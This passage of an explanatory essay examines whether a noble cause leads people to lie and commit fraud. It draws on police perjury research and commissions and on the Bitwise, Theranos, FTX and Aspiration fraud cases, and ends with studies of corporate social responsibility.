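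Dissonance theory also has problems in the laboratory. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a classic dissonance experiment, run in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote essays against their own views. Those who felt free to refuse changed their minds no more than those who didn't, although the theory predicts that they would. This weakens the argument that people defend a bad decision because they were responsible for it, though sunk costs and loss framing could still make them persist.

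### From persistence to fraud

A manager who persists with a failing project does not necessarily break any rules, but may be tempted to break them when its funders would stop paying if they knew the truth. Suppose a founder misses a sales target and expects a large contract next month. She reports the contract as already signed, intending to make the figure true before anybody checks. If the contract falls through, an honest report would reveal both the poor sales and the lie, so she needs a larger lie to hide them.

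The escalation experiments do not capture the legal risk she now faces. At first, telling the truth would have embarrassed her somewhat and perhaps lost her the company. After she has raised money on a false figure, it could send her to prison. Even somebody who cared nothing for the mission or the money already spent would then have a strong reason to keep lying. Later lies in a long fraud are therefore weak evidence of why it began.

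### Bitwise Industries

Irma Olguin Jr. and Jake Soberal founded the company that became Bitwise Industries in Fresno, California, around 2013. They wanted to create technology jobs for people with few opportunities, revive run-down urban areas and show that this could be profitable. Bitwise trained apprentices, sold software and other services, and renovated buildings to rent out. By the end of 2021 it had raised more than $70 million from investors.

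Bitwise was losing money quickly. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Johnston, 2023) gives an FBI agent's sworn account of the case, based on interviews, bank records and the founders' admissions. A chief financial officer who joined in 2020 applied standard accounting rules and cut that year's revenue figure from about $30 million to $9 million. The founders told him he was wrong and asked him to check again. He got the same answer and left in September 2021, partly because they kept wanting to use the more flattering method. Bitwise then went more than a year without a chief financial officer.

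In May 2022 a London private equity firm signed a nonbinding agreement to invest $150 million, but it withdrew less than three weeks later because the founders would not show it their bank statements. The next month the founders began sending other investors bank statements they had altered. The table lists some of the main falsehoods Johnston describes.

| When | What one or both founders claimed | The truth | What the falsehood helped obtain |
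|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Bitwise had $44 million in cash at the end of 2021 | About $11.7 million | Confidence from the board and investors |
| June 2022 | Altered bank statements showed more than $20 million on March 31 | About $325,000 | Part of more than $38 million from investors |
| June 2022 | The London firm's investment was on track | The founders had signed its termination two weeks earlier | More than $35 million for a 95 percent stake in Bitwise's buildings |
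| By December 2022 | An audit had just been finished and showed 2020 revenue of $30 million | Auditors had finished it in April and found $9 million | Concealment of the real audit from an investor |
| January to March 2023 | Bitwise was the sole owner of the buildings, and its board had approved using them as collateral | Bitwise had sold most of its stake, and the board's signatures were forged | More than $20 million in loans |
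| April 2023 | A bank statement showed $65 million | Less than $2 million | A $1 million loan |

Several of these lies protected earlier ones. The founders said they had changed the audit's date so that investors would not realize they had been hiding it. They needed the $1 million loan to repay a company that had bought the rights to Bitwise's tax credits, because they had kept the government's checks when they arrived. Soberal had already forged a letter from a bank to gain more time. Two days after the loan came through, Bitwise sent that company all the money.

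Bitwise ran out of cash at the end of May 2023, and about 900 employees and apprentices lost their jobs. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought a civil case over the founders' fundraising, and both founders agreed to settle (SEC, 2023). In the criminal case, they pleaded guilty to wire fraud and conspiracy (IRS, *Bitwise founders plead guilty to $115 million fraud scheme*, 2024). In December 2024 a judge sentenced Soberal to 11 years in prison and Olguin to nine (IRS, *Bitwise founders sentenced to 11 years and 9 years in prison*, 2024).

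### Why the founders did it

At the sentencing hearing, Soberal described something much like what Schaumberg and Wiltermuth studied. KVPR's *In texts, Bitwise Industries co-founders celebrated defrauding ‘old, white, conservative rich dudes’* (2024) quotes him as saying, "If Bitwise was good, I was good." He also said he had believed he had to lie for the company to succeed, and that nobody would be hurt in the meantime. But he was speaking to a judge who was about to sentence him, so he had reason to present himself as misguided rather than greedy.

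The prosecutor told the court that the founders were chasing ego and notoriety and had used their values as a weapon to bring in more money. The month before the collapse, Soberal texted Olguin about rich conservatives raving about their "crazy, money-losing, progressive ideas". He seems to have enjoyed the deception, or at least the admiration it won, but the message doesn't show that he had stopped believing in those ideas.

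Both founders also gained financially. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Bitwise Industries Founders Irma Olguin Jr. and Jake Soberal Charged* states that much of the money went to payroll and benefits, including their own salaries of $600,000 a year each, and to fitting out offices and repaying earlier lenders. Their salaries made up about 2 percent of a payroll of roughly $60 million a year. Most of the money kept the company running, but the founders' income and fame also depended on that. By contrast, a lender named Adler, who defrauded people whose money he had lent to Bitwise, told the court that his motive was pure greed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

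Founders who cared only about the mission could have cut back to a smaller company that trained fewer people. Instead, Bitwise was still approving new hires the week before it collapsed, and had given highly paid jobs to unqualified friends and relatives. The founders also borrowed from their own employees. In March 2023, an employee of more than five years lent the company $100,000 after they gave him the impression that it was financially sound. The founders wanted to help workers, yet they took a worker's money with little chance of paying it back. Escalation and fear of exposure explain this better than noble cause corruption alone, although the founders may have told themselves that one more investment would save everyone.

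The mission's effect on other people is better documented than its effect on the founders. Johnston reports that the lead investor in an earlier funding round had little financial information and relied on conversations with Soberal. The investor knew the business plan was risky, but the company's goals and inclusive culture matched his own values. When the London firm withdrew, the founders told him that Bitwise had ended the deal because the firm did not share those values. An ordinary software company would have found it harder to explain away the loss of $150 million in this way.

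Some employees objected. One accountant refused to change the accounts, and the company's president complained to Olguin about a false bank statement that Soberal had sent to a lender. Olguin assured her that the false claims would be corrected. None of these warnings appears to have reached the board, which got its financial information from the founders. The London firm protected itself by asking for bank statements and leaving when it didn't get them. The investor that had bought the buildings asked for statements after it had paid, and Soberal sent it altered ones. Statements sent directly by the bank would have exposed the fraud.

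## Evidence from policing

Courts and public inquiries have repeatedly found that police officers lie to convict people they believe are guilty. The records are much better evidence that officers lie than of why they lie. The same lies often helped the officers make arrests, win promotion or earn overtime, and we know about their motives mostly from what they said after investigators caught them.

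### The Dirty Harry problem

In the 1971 film *Dirty Harry*, a police inspector tortures a kidnapper to find out where he has buried a girl with very little air. *The Dirty Harry Problem* (Klockars, 1980) names a moral dilemma after the film. It arises when an officer's aim is urgent and unquestionably good, and only a dirty means will achieve it. In Klockars's view, the officer then does wrong whether he uses the dirty means, uses one that isn't dirty enough to work, or walks away.

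Klockars was more worried about officers who think they have found a way out of the dilemma. Some turn cynical or stop caring, while others care so passionately that they use dirty means too readily or too crudely. He concluded that the authorities must punish officers who use such means, and the agencies that endorse them, even when the aim was good. Expecting punishment gives an officer a reason to keep dirty means for cases where he thinks the result is worth his career, though punishment seems harsh on an officer who saves a child.

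Few documented cases resemble the film. The detective who plants a glove does so after the murder, when nobody's life depends on acting quickly, and most of the lies in the records below concern drugs. The film's audience also knows that the kidnapper is guilty, whereas a real officer may be wrong about a suspect.

### How the term spread

Kleinig (2002) traced the term "noble cause corruption" to about 1988. Foley (2000), in *Police Perjury*, lists it as a Scottish expression for securing convictions on evidence that the police have "improved". It became familiar in England in the early 1990s, after courts had freed several people wrongly convicted of IRA bombings, and Paul Condon, then head of London's Metropolitan Police, used it in public. In 1999 Harrison, an American police chief, described such corruption in the FBI's magazine as an unstated norm of police conduct. Crank and Caldero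 (2000) wrote a book about it, *Police Ethics*, to help officers think about ethical dilemmas in their work.

Kleinig complains that the label makes the conduct sound respectable. Anyone who calls an act noble cause corruption also accepts a claim about the officer's motive, often without evidence. *Noble Cause Corruption Revisited* instead proposes "task-related rule-breaking", which covers violations that benefit either society or the police organization. That term would apply whether a detective planted the glove to protect the public or to improve his unit's record of solved murders.

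### Conflicting demands

Kleinig also argued that police training and rules do not always suit the situations officers meet on the street. Cooper (2012), in *Noble cause corruption as a consequence of role conflict*, develops a related theory that officers break rules because their role makes conflicting demands on them. For example, a captain may want arrests, while a judge wants officers to follow rules that sometimes let criminals go. On this account, the detective may break rules simply because he finds it harder to disappoint his captain than to disappoint a judge, even if he is not a zealot.

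Loyens (2014), in *Rule bending by morally disengaged detectives*, looked for such conflicts in two teams of detectives in an unnamed West European country. Over 21 months she observed them for almost 300 hours and interviewed 20 people. The detectives mostly investigated illegal employment and illegal residence. Of the 400 dilemmas they described, 25 were about whether to follow a rule. Some detectives had considered holding back a request until their favorite magistrate was on duty. Others split an investigation into several files, so that a suspect who exercised his right to see the evidence would see very little of it. One described having labor inspectors apply for a search warrant that the police could not get themselves, and called this "totally illegal" but done "with good reason".

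The good reason was often just a successful investigation, a more modest cause than saving a life. The presence of other agencies also mattered. One detective had found three women working illegally as prostitutes and wanted to let one or two stay in exchange for information. She followed procedure because other agencies were there, and said that otherwise her team would have lied to the immigration service or not called it. Loyens does not reveal which detectives actually broke rules, in order to protect them. She treats her findings as hypotheses for others to test.

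### Surveys of officers

Crank, Flaherty and Giacomazzi (2007), in *The Noble Cause*, surveyed deputies at a sheriff's office in the western United States. Their 12 questions measured support for the cause itself, roughly getting bad guys off the street, rather than willingness to break the law for it. The answers fell into three clusters, so support for the cause is not a single attitude. Support was not linked to crime, though one might expect a link if seeing more crime made officers more zealous. Deputies who supported the cause more strongly tended to think better of their administrators, though not consistently.

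It makes sense to separate the cause from its corruption, because a deputy can care a great deal about locking up criminals and never plant evidence. But for the same reason, the survey cannot show whether caring more leads to more corruption. In 2011 Scott Wolfe and Alex Piquero came closer with a survey of 483 Philadelphia officers. Those who thought their department treated them fairly were less likely to believe that a good end justifies breaking the rules, and less likely to have records of misconduct. The causation could run either way, since officers may resent a department that has disciplined them.

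Porter and Warrender (2009), in *A multivariate model of police deviance*, compared corruption, crime and other misconduct by police. Such comparisons matter because noble cause corruption is a useful category only if it differs in substance from other misconduct. If it does, the officers who fabricate evidence should often be different people from those who take bribes.

Officers may not answer honestly when researchers ask about perjury. Foley asked New York officers to judge short descriptions of arrests in which an officer might lie under oath. In a pilot with 48 questionnaires, some officers gave every case the same rating. Foley thought that they might be lying, might not want to take part, or might sincerely believe that no officer would commit perjury. It was also very hot in the building, which had no air conditioning. Before surveying 508 officers at the police shooting range in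 1998, he added a test to identify people who give flattering answers about themselves.

*Noble Cause Corruption Revisited* concluded in 2017 that empirical research was still exploratory and had made "surprisingly little progress" after more than three decades of scholarly attention. Officers' actions are much better documented than their thinking.

### "Dropsy" testimony

In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the Supreme Court barred state courts from using evidence that police had obtained through an illegal search. If an officer searched a man without good reason and found drugs in his pocket, prosecutors could no longer use the drugs to convict him. But if the man had dropped the drugs on the ground, the officer could legally pick them up and arrest him.

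Younger (1970), in *People v. McMurty*, describes how police testimony changed after *Mapp* in New York, where he had worked as a lawyer before becoming a judge. Before *Mapp*, officers typically testified that they had stopped somebody for little or no reason and searched him. For the first few months after the ruling, they kept telling the truth, and courts excluded the evidence. Then they began to testify, often in identical language, that the suspect had dropped the drugs. Lawyers called this "dropsy" testimony.

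Younger cites Barlow's study of arrests for minor drug possession in Manhattan from 1960 to 1962. The table gives the number of complaints in which officers said the suspect had dropped the drugs.

| Officers | Before *Mapp* | After *Mapp* | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics squad | 205 | 298 | 45% |
| Plainclothes | 32 | 55 | 72% |
| Uniformed | 69 | 128 | 86% |
| All | 306 | 481 | 57% |

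The passage Younger quotes gives the increase for uniformed officers as 79.6 percent, which does not match the counts in the same passage, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. The numbers would also have risen if officers had made more drug arrests. But an innocent explanation is hard to find, because *Mapp* gave suspects a reason to keep drugs in their pockets. James McMurty, the defendant in Younger's case, had four or five previous convictions and knew that an illegal search was his only defense. He testified that dropping his marijuana was the last thing he would have done, and that he had been hoping the officer would search him.

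Foley describes a 1968 study by Columbia University law students, which concluded that uniformed officers were inventing grounds for arrest to get around *Mapp*. Two judges and two prosecutors whom the students interviewed believed this too. But the percentages Foley reports from the study closely match Barlow's, so the two studies may not be independent evidence.

Younger could not tell whether McMurty or the officer was lying. Each story was believable on its own, and the law put the burden of proof on the defendant, so Younger reluctantly allowed the evidence. The lie was safe because a judge had to decide each case by itself, even though hundreds of suspects a year could not all have been that careless.

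Officers told the truth before *Mapp*, when it did not hurt their cases, and lied afterward, when the truth would have lost the case, so they were not lying out of habit. They wanted the convictions, but they could have wanted them to protect the public or to protect their own records. Younger thought that police saw themselves as fighting a war on two fronts, against criminals and against "liberal" rules that freed people who ought to be in jail. That was a critic's interpretation, though an informed one. It is also hard to see a small container of marijuana as an emergency that required perjury.

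### Two commissions

The Mollen Commission (New York City Commission To Investigate Allegations of Police Corruption, 1994) spent 22 months investigating the city's police. According to Foley, it found falsification so common that officers had their own word for it, "testilying". One officer told the commission that his colleagues saw such lies as "doing God's work". But the commission also described officers who lied to hide their own crimes, or made arrests late in a shift to earn overtime, which they called trading "collars for dollars".

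Foley gives an example from the same year. Police arrested two sergeants and 31 officers from one Manhattan precinct for robbing drug dealers, planting drugs on them and lying about it in reports and in court. Courts later set aside 125 sentences. An arrest report from one of these officers would look much like one from a colleague who lied only to put dealers in prison.

The Wood Royal Commission investigated the New South Wales police in Australia from 1994 to 1997. It used the term "process corruption" for abuses of the justice system such as fabricating evidence, usually to secure a conviction. The term describes what officers did without specifying their motives.

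*An Exploratory Study of Noble Cause Corruption* (Merrington, Lauchs and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the testimony of five officers from around Kings Cross, a Sydney nightlife district, who had agreed to tell the commission about their own corruption. They described "loading up" dealers (planting drugs on them) and "verballing" (inventing a confession). Trevor Haken preferred to say that the police had returned property to the person who previously had it. Another officer, Scullion, said that police sometimes testified as if they had seen or heard what a civilian witness had reported, because civilians were unreliable in court. He agreed that this felt easier to justify than making something up.

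The officers said they falsified evidence only against guilty people, mostly in minor cases, and that most of their evidence was honest. They thought the courts were a joke and that juries did not believe police. They had learned the methods by copying senior colleagues, and expected those colleagues to shun them if they refused. One officer, Demol, said he had not needed to falsify evidence when he worked in a drug unit that had listening devices and undercover agents.

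Merrington and colleagues conclude that the officers wanted to do their job properly and that their reward was job satisfaction. All five had also taken money, but they said that colleagues who took none fabricated evidence too. If that is true, greed cannot be the whole explanation, but the claim rests on the testimony of five men explaining their own crimes to a public inquiry. Haken also said that some police extorted money from criminals by threatening to arrest them and fabricate confessions, so a method of convicting the guilty had also become a source of income.

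### Wrongful convictions

The National Registry of Exonerations collects cases in which American courts or officials have cleared a convicted person after new evidence of innocence. In 2020 it reported that official misconduct had contributed to 54 percent of the convictions in 2,400 exonerations since 1989. Police had committed misconduct in 35 percent of the cases and prosecutors in 30 percent, with some overlap. The most common kind, concealing evidence that would have helped the defendant, occurred in 44 percent of all cases. Official misconduct has been more common in recent exonerations. The registry found it in 104 of the 147 exonerations it recorded in 2024, or 71 percent.

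These figures show that officers who are sure of a suspect's guilt can be wrong. The Sydney officers' assurance that they fabricated evidence only against the guilty is therefore weak evidence, since a mistaken officer would have said the same. The figures cannot be used to estimate how often police frame people, because nobody knows how many wrongful convictions go undiscovered, and convictions are often overturned on evidence of misconduct.

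Misconduct was more common in convictions for more serious crimes. Noble cause corruption predicts this, because a detective would be more willing to lie to convict a murderer than a shoplifter. But a murder case also brings more pressure from superiors and the press, and more credit for solving it. Lawyers trying to free a prisoner also search murder files more thoroughly, so they are more likely to find any misconduct.

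The registry does not sort misconduct by motive, and some of its cases had nothing to do with a good cause. In Chicago, Sergeant Ronald Watts and his team planted drugs on residents of a public housing project, many of whom said they had refused to pay him off. Courts have since thrown out more than 200 of the resulting convictions.

### Good cause or self-interest?

Officers who frame suspects can have selfish reasons. Edward Droge, a New York officer, told an inquiry in the early 1970s that smart dealers carried only enough drugs for a minor charge, so officers added a few bags from their own supply to get a serious charge, which counted for more toward promotion. Paul Lawrence, a Vermont officer, went to prison for falsely testifying in hundreds of drug cases that he had bought drugs from people he had never seen. Foley says Lawrence wanted notoriety.

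Habit may matter as well, since officers who often lie to suspects may need less of a cause to lie to a judge. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, finds that officers commonly lie in court and in reports to secure convictions. American law also lets them lie to suspects during questioning, which England, France, Germany and Japan ban or tightly restrict. The institute suggests that this permission encourages the other lies.

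Officers' accounts of their motives rarely establish what those motives were. A retired Amsterdam officer told the sociologist Maurice Punch that he had swapped a dealer's fake heroin for real heroin to get a conviction, but only after he was "one thousand percent certain" of the man's guilt. He could no longer lose his job, so he had less reason to lie than a serving officer. But Foley points out that he might have been acting for the public, for himself or for a department that wanted results. He could have been certain of the dealer's guilt whichever motive he had.

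Researchers could learn more by studying what happens when the rewards change. If a department stopped counting arrests toward promotion and its officers then fabricated less evidence, ambition would explain at least part of the problem. The effect of overtime pay has already been partly tested. In 2021 the economists Aaron Chalfin and Felipe Goncalves reported that Dallas officers made fewer but higher-quality arrests near the end of their shifts, when an arrest usually meant paid overtime. Most of those officers apparently preferred going home to earning the extra money. But the study measured arrests rather than lying, and a minority who made arrests for the overtime pay would barely affect the average.

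Officers' choice of victims is also evidence of their motives. If they lie for the sake of justice, we would expect them to mostly frame people they have strong independent reasons to suspect, and to stop when good evidence points to someone else. Watts's team did not fit the first prediction. Detectives who hide evidence of another suspect do not fit the second, unless they sincerely think the evidence is worthless. In those cases, a wish to protect a reputation or two years of work explains their conduct better than a wish to protect the public.

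Researchers could also check whether officers caught fabricating evidence steal or take bribes more often than their colleagues. Messages and secret recordings from before an investigation would be better evidence of motive than testimony given after it, because the officers would not yet have needed an excuse.

Many officers probably lie both to help victims and to earn a promotion or overtime. People in the Singapore die-roll experiment seem to have lied more for charity when they also kept a small share. If officers are similar, taking away the promotion or overtime could prevent a good deal of lying, even among those who sincerely believe they lie for the victims.

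## Fraud at start-ups with a public mission

The trials over Theranos, a blood-testing company, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, produced good evidence that a public mission helped the founders win trust. There was weaker evidence that a mission led anyone to lie, and most of it came from one witness at the FTX trial. Cases like these can't show whether mission-driven start-ups commit fraud more often than others, and no published study appears to have compared their fraud rates.

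### What Theranos's blood tests could do

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip instead of a vial from the arm. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her romantic partner, joined in 2009 and became its president. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen summarized the evidence from their two trials in the appeals court's opinion, reprinted in *Appendix* (2026). *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023) gives more detail, but prosecutors wrote it to defend Holmes's conviction.

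The Edison, the only Theranos device ever used to test patients' blood, ran at most 12 kinds of test. Theranos ran the rest on machines from other manufacturers, some of which it had modified. Erika Cheung, a laboratory associate, testified that about one in four of the Edison's quality checks failed. When Theranos began testing customers of the pharmacy chain Walgreens in September 2013, it had not validated any test for patients on any version of its device.

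Holmes and Balwani raised more than $800 million. The table compares some of what they told investors and partners with the trial evidence.

| Subject | What investors or partners heard | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tests | The device could run tests covered by more than 1,000 billing codes | It ran 12 at most |
| Drug companies | Ten of the 15 largest had validated the device | Pfizer and Schering-Plough had not; Holmes put their logos on reports that Theranos wrote |
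| The military | Soldiers were using the device in war zones and on medical helicopters | The military never got past initial trials and never treated a soldier with it |
| Past revenue | More than $200 million from military and drug company projects | About $10 million |
| Walgreens | Theranos would be in 900 stores in 2015 | Walgreens had cut its target for that year from 500 stores to 200 |

Holmes and Balwani also staged demonstrations. Visitors gave blood and sat in a room with a Theranos device that appeared to be testing the blood. According to Nguyen, the device was running a "null protocol" while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other companies' machines.

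Some of the most important lies came when Theranos was short of money. It could barely pay its staff in 2009, and in April 2010 Holmes sent Walgreens the reports with the added logos. In November 2013 it had about $15 million left, enough for roughly two months at its spending rate of up to $2 million a week. The next month Holmes made the $200 million revenue claim to the investment firm PFM.

### Staff who objected

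Several scientists resigned before the Walgreens launch because they did not want to test patients on unreliable devices. Holmes responded that she had made a promise to the customer and had little choice. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, repeatedly raised concerns with her and Balwani, and concluded that they cared more about publicity and fundraising than about patients. He resigned in November 2014, feeling pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. His replacement was Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours that year.

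Tyler Shultz, an employee whose grandfather sat on the board, took similar concerns to Holmes. In 2015 Holmes and Balwani learned that the *Wall Street Journal* reporter John Carreyrou was investigating the company, and they identified Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff as his likely sources. According to Colthurst and colleagues, Holmes tried to silence all three by threatening them with lawsuits. She admitted at trial that she had been aggressive and said she regretted it.

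### What the jury did and did not find

The jury convicted Holmes on four counts, one of conspiring to defraud investors and three of defrauding particular investors. It could not agree on three counts about people who had invested in 2013, and it acquitted her on the remaining four, which concerned patients. The judge sentenced her to 11 years and three months. A separate jury convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those about patients, and he received a sentence of almost 13 years.

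The acquittals mean that prosecutors did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Holmes had defrauded patients, not that the tests worked. One woman's results wrongly indicated that she was going to miscarry, and another's that she had HIV. In 2016 Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 patient results that its device had produced in 2014 and 2015. The jury also did not have to decide why Holmes lied, because fraud requires an intent to deceive but no particular motive.

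The appeals court upheld both defendants' convictions in February 2025 and issued an amended opinion that December. The Supreme Court has since refused to hear Balwani's case (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes has asked the Trump administration to shorten her sentence (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). She will reportedly move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

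### What the mission did at Theranos

Holmes's mission could have been her motive for the fraud, a way to raise money and win trust, a way to silence doubters, or an excuse she made afterwards.

The evidence on motive is ambiguous. Holmes never sold her shares, and her lawyers argued that she believed in the technology. A founder who was sure that cheap, painless testing would save lives might have lied to keep the company going until the technology worked. That belief does not easily explain why she let an unreliable device produce results for patients, the people the mission was supposed to help, though she could have told herself that the eventual benefit justified a few wrong results. A desire to stay famous could equally have led her to tell the same lies.

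There is much better evidence that Holmes used the mission to persuade investors. The false stories about wounded soldiers made the device sound humane and proven. But investors also relied on claims that had nothing to do with doing good. Daniel Mosley, a lawyer who invested, described the supposed Pfizer report as the most extensive evidence he had of the technology's reliability. Lisa Peterson, who handled an investment for the DeVos family, testified that she avoided checking too much because she was afraid of upsetting Holmes and losing the chance to invest. An ordinary start-up can exploit that fear just as well.

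The court record mostly shows Theranos silencing doubters with deadlines and lawyers rather than appeals to its mission. Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* adds that Holmes told staff the minilab, a later device, was the most important thing humanity had ever built, and that anyone who didn't believe this should leave. At trial, she said she had hidden the use of other companies' machines to protect trade secrets, and did not use the mission as her main excuse.

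### How FTX used its customers' money

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019. FTX customers deposited money to buy and sell cryptocurrency, and he assured them that their money was safe. Many had wired their dollars to bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified that he changed the exchange's software on Bankman-Fried's instructions so that Alameda's balance could fall below zero. No ordinary customer had this privilege. Alameda could also borrow up to $65 billion, so in practice it could take whatever customers had deposited.

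Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had dated Bankman-Fried, testified that the firm took about $14 billion from FTX customers and paid some of it back. When Alameda's lenders wanted their loans repaid in June 2022, it used customers' money to repay them. Ellison prepared seven versions of a balance sheet for one lender, and said Bankman-Fried picked one that hid what Alameda had borrowed from FTX.

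Customers' money also paid for property, political donations and investments (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). When FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy the following year, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan also said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand.

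### Ellison's testimony and effective altruism

Ellison told the jury that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think utilitarians could justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal". She said he believed the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She said that being around this thinking made her more willing to lie and steal over time, and that when she started at Alameda, she would not have believed she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders.

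Bankman-Fried had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. When Bankman-Fried was a student, William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away. Bankman-Fried later worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he recruited many of Alameda's first employees from the movement. In 2022 his FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill as an unpaid adviser, promised about $160 million to causes that included preventing pandemics and making AI safe. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill condemned the fraud and pointed to passages he had written against doing harm for the greater good.

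Bankman-Fried's statements about ethics conflict. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he was willing to take it repeatedly. That November, days after FTX failed, the *Vox* journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by text message whether "the ethics stuff" was mostly a front. He said yes, then added that it wasn't all a front, "but it's a lot". He later said he had been talking about companies' public relations, not his own wish to do good.

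### What the mission did at FTX

Ellison's testimony is more direct evidence of motive than anything from the Theranos trials. She had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to blame Bankman-Fried's influence, and she later got a two-year sentence. But he had already said similar things in public, when they did him no obvious good. Even if he never believed the argument himself, it may have made it easier for her to commit fraud. She still seems to have felt guilty, because she testified that when FTX collapsed she was relieved that she didn't have to lie anymore.

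Kaplan thought that Bankman-Fried wanted political power and had made a bad bet about getting caught. Bankman-Fried's spending is poor evidence of whether he believed in utilitarianism, because the theory can justify purchases that also look self-interested. A donation to a politician might serve pandemic prevention or his own ambition, and a utilitarian could defend even an expensive celebrity advertisement if it brought in more money to give away.

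Bankman-Fried clearly used the mission to build trust. Ellison testified that he swapped a luxury company car for a Toyota because it was better for his image, and journalists often mentioned the Toyota alongside his promise to give away his fortune. Still, the lie that mattered most to customers was that their deposits were safe, and an exchange with no public mission could have told the same lie. There is little sign that he silenced critics by appealing to the mission, since Ellison described being persuaded rather than silenced.

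At trial Bankman-Fried denied stealing and did not claim to have done it for a good cause. But his lawyers cited his charity and unselfishness when they asked for a lighter sentence.

Bankman-Fried's main argument on appeal was that the judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that customers would eventually get their money back. Molly White notes in her newsletter that one of those investments, a stake in the AI company Anthropic, became very valuable and helped to repay them. The appeals court rejected the argument in June 2026. It held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). On that reasoning, believing that the money will do more good elsewhere is no defense either.

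Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the week of that ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). A separate request for a new trial had already failed. In September he asked the Supreme Court to decide whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in fraud trials like his, and whether his $11 billion forfeiture order is constitutional. The government's reply was due on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

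### Aspiration

Aspiration offered bank accounts to people who did not want their money to finance oil companies, and sold tree planting to businesses that wanted to offset their emissions. Its co-founder Joseph Sanberg agreed in August 2025 to plead guilty to wire fraud that cost investors and lenders about $248 million. Prosecutors said he recruited friends and small organizations to pose as tree-planting customers, then secretly paid their bills so that Aspiration appeared to be earning money from them. He also gave investors a forged letter stating that the company had $250 million in cash, when it had less than $1 million.

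The mission helped the fraud unusually directly because it was also the product. A company that buys software notices if the software never arrives, but someone who pays for trees on another continent has little reason to check, and a fake customer has none. The case is weaker evidence about Sanberg's motive, since he had borrowed $145 million against his shares in the company and stood to lose them if its value fell.

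### Why famous cases can't show that missions cause fraud

The cases of Theranos, Aspiration and Bitwise, the Fresno company whose founders forged bank statements, don't by themselves show whether a mission makes fraud more likely. To find out, we would need real counts for all four cells of this table. The numbers are invented, and assume 10,000 start-ups, of which 1,000 have a public mission.

| | Committed fraud | Did not commit fraud |
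|---|---|---|
| Public mission | 20 (such as Theranos) | 980 |
| No public mission | 180 (such as HeadSpin, a software-testing company) | 8,820 |

If 1,000 of 10,000 start-ups have a public mission, and 20 of these and 180 of the others commit fraud, the rate is 2 percent in both groups and the mission makes no difference. Someone who collected only the 20 mission-driven frauds could not discover this. Collecting all 200 frauds would show that a tenth involved a mission, but interpreting that figure requires knowing that a tenth of all start-ups have one. If there were only 380 honest mission-driven start-ups instead of 980, the same 20 frauds would be 5 percent of the group, and the mission would appear to raise the risk of fraud.

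Undetected fraud makes this harder, because it gets counted in the right-hand column. Journalists may look more closely at dishonest founders who claimed a public mission than at other dishonest founders, which would make start-ups with a mission seem more prone to fraud than they are. Or investors may trust founders with a mission and never check, so that more of their fraud goes undetected.

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how much fraud goes undetected at large American public companies. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, whether or not they had done anything wrong. By comparing how much fraud was discovered at these companies and at others, the researchers estimated that only about a third of frauds are normally detected. They concluded that about 10 percent of large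 public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. There is no comparable estimate for start-ups, which publish far less about their finances.

A good study would classify start-ups by what they promised when they first raised money, before anyone knew how they would turn out. It would match those with a public mission to others of the same age, industry and size, and look equally hard for fraud in both groups. If 2 percent of ordinary start-ups commit fraud, researchers would need about 1,140 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled rate. They would also need to decide whether to count lawbreaking that doesn't defraud investors, such as Uber's. Even then, a higher rate among start-ups with a mission might only mean that people inclined to exaggerate like to found companies with grand missions.

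### Research on social responsibility and later misconduct

The closest systematic evidence is on corporate social responsibility, meaning what companies do for society or the environment beyond what the law requires, and the results conflict. In 2008 Diego Prior and colleagues studied 593 companies in 26 countries and found that those with better social records manipulated their reported earnings more. In 2012 Yongtae Kim and colleagues found that socially responsible companies in the United States manipulated their earnings less, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission investigated them less often.

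Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong (2013) found that in 49 large American companies, more social responsibility was followed by more irresponsible conduct, especially when the chief executive cared about appearing moral. They interpreted this as moral licensing, which fits List and Momeni's finding that workers shirked more after hearing about their employer's charity. But 49 companies is a small sample, and harm and good works could be related for other reasons. Matthew Kotchen and Jon Moon (2012) found that companies that do more harm also do more good, and argued that they use the good works to make up for the harm. A company that expects a scandal might start its good works beforehand, which would produce the same pattern as licensing.

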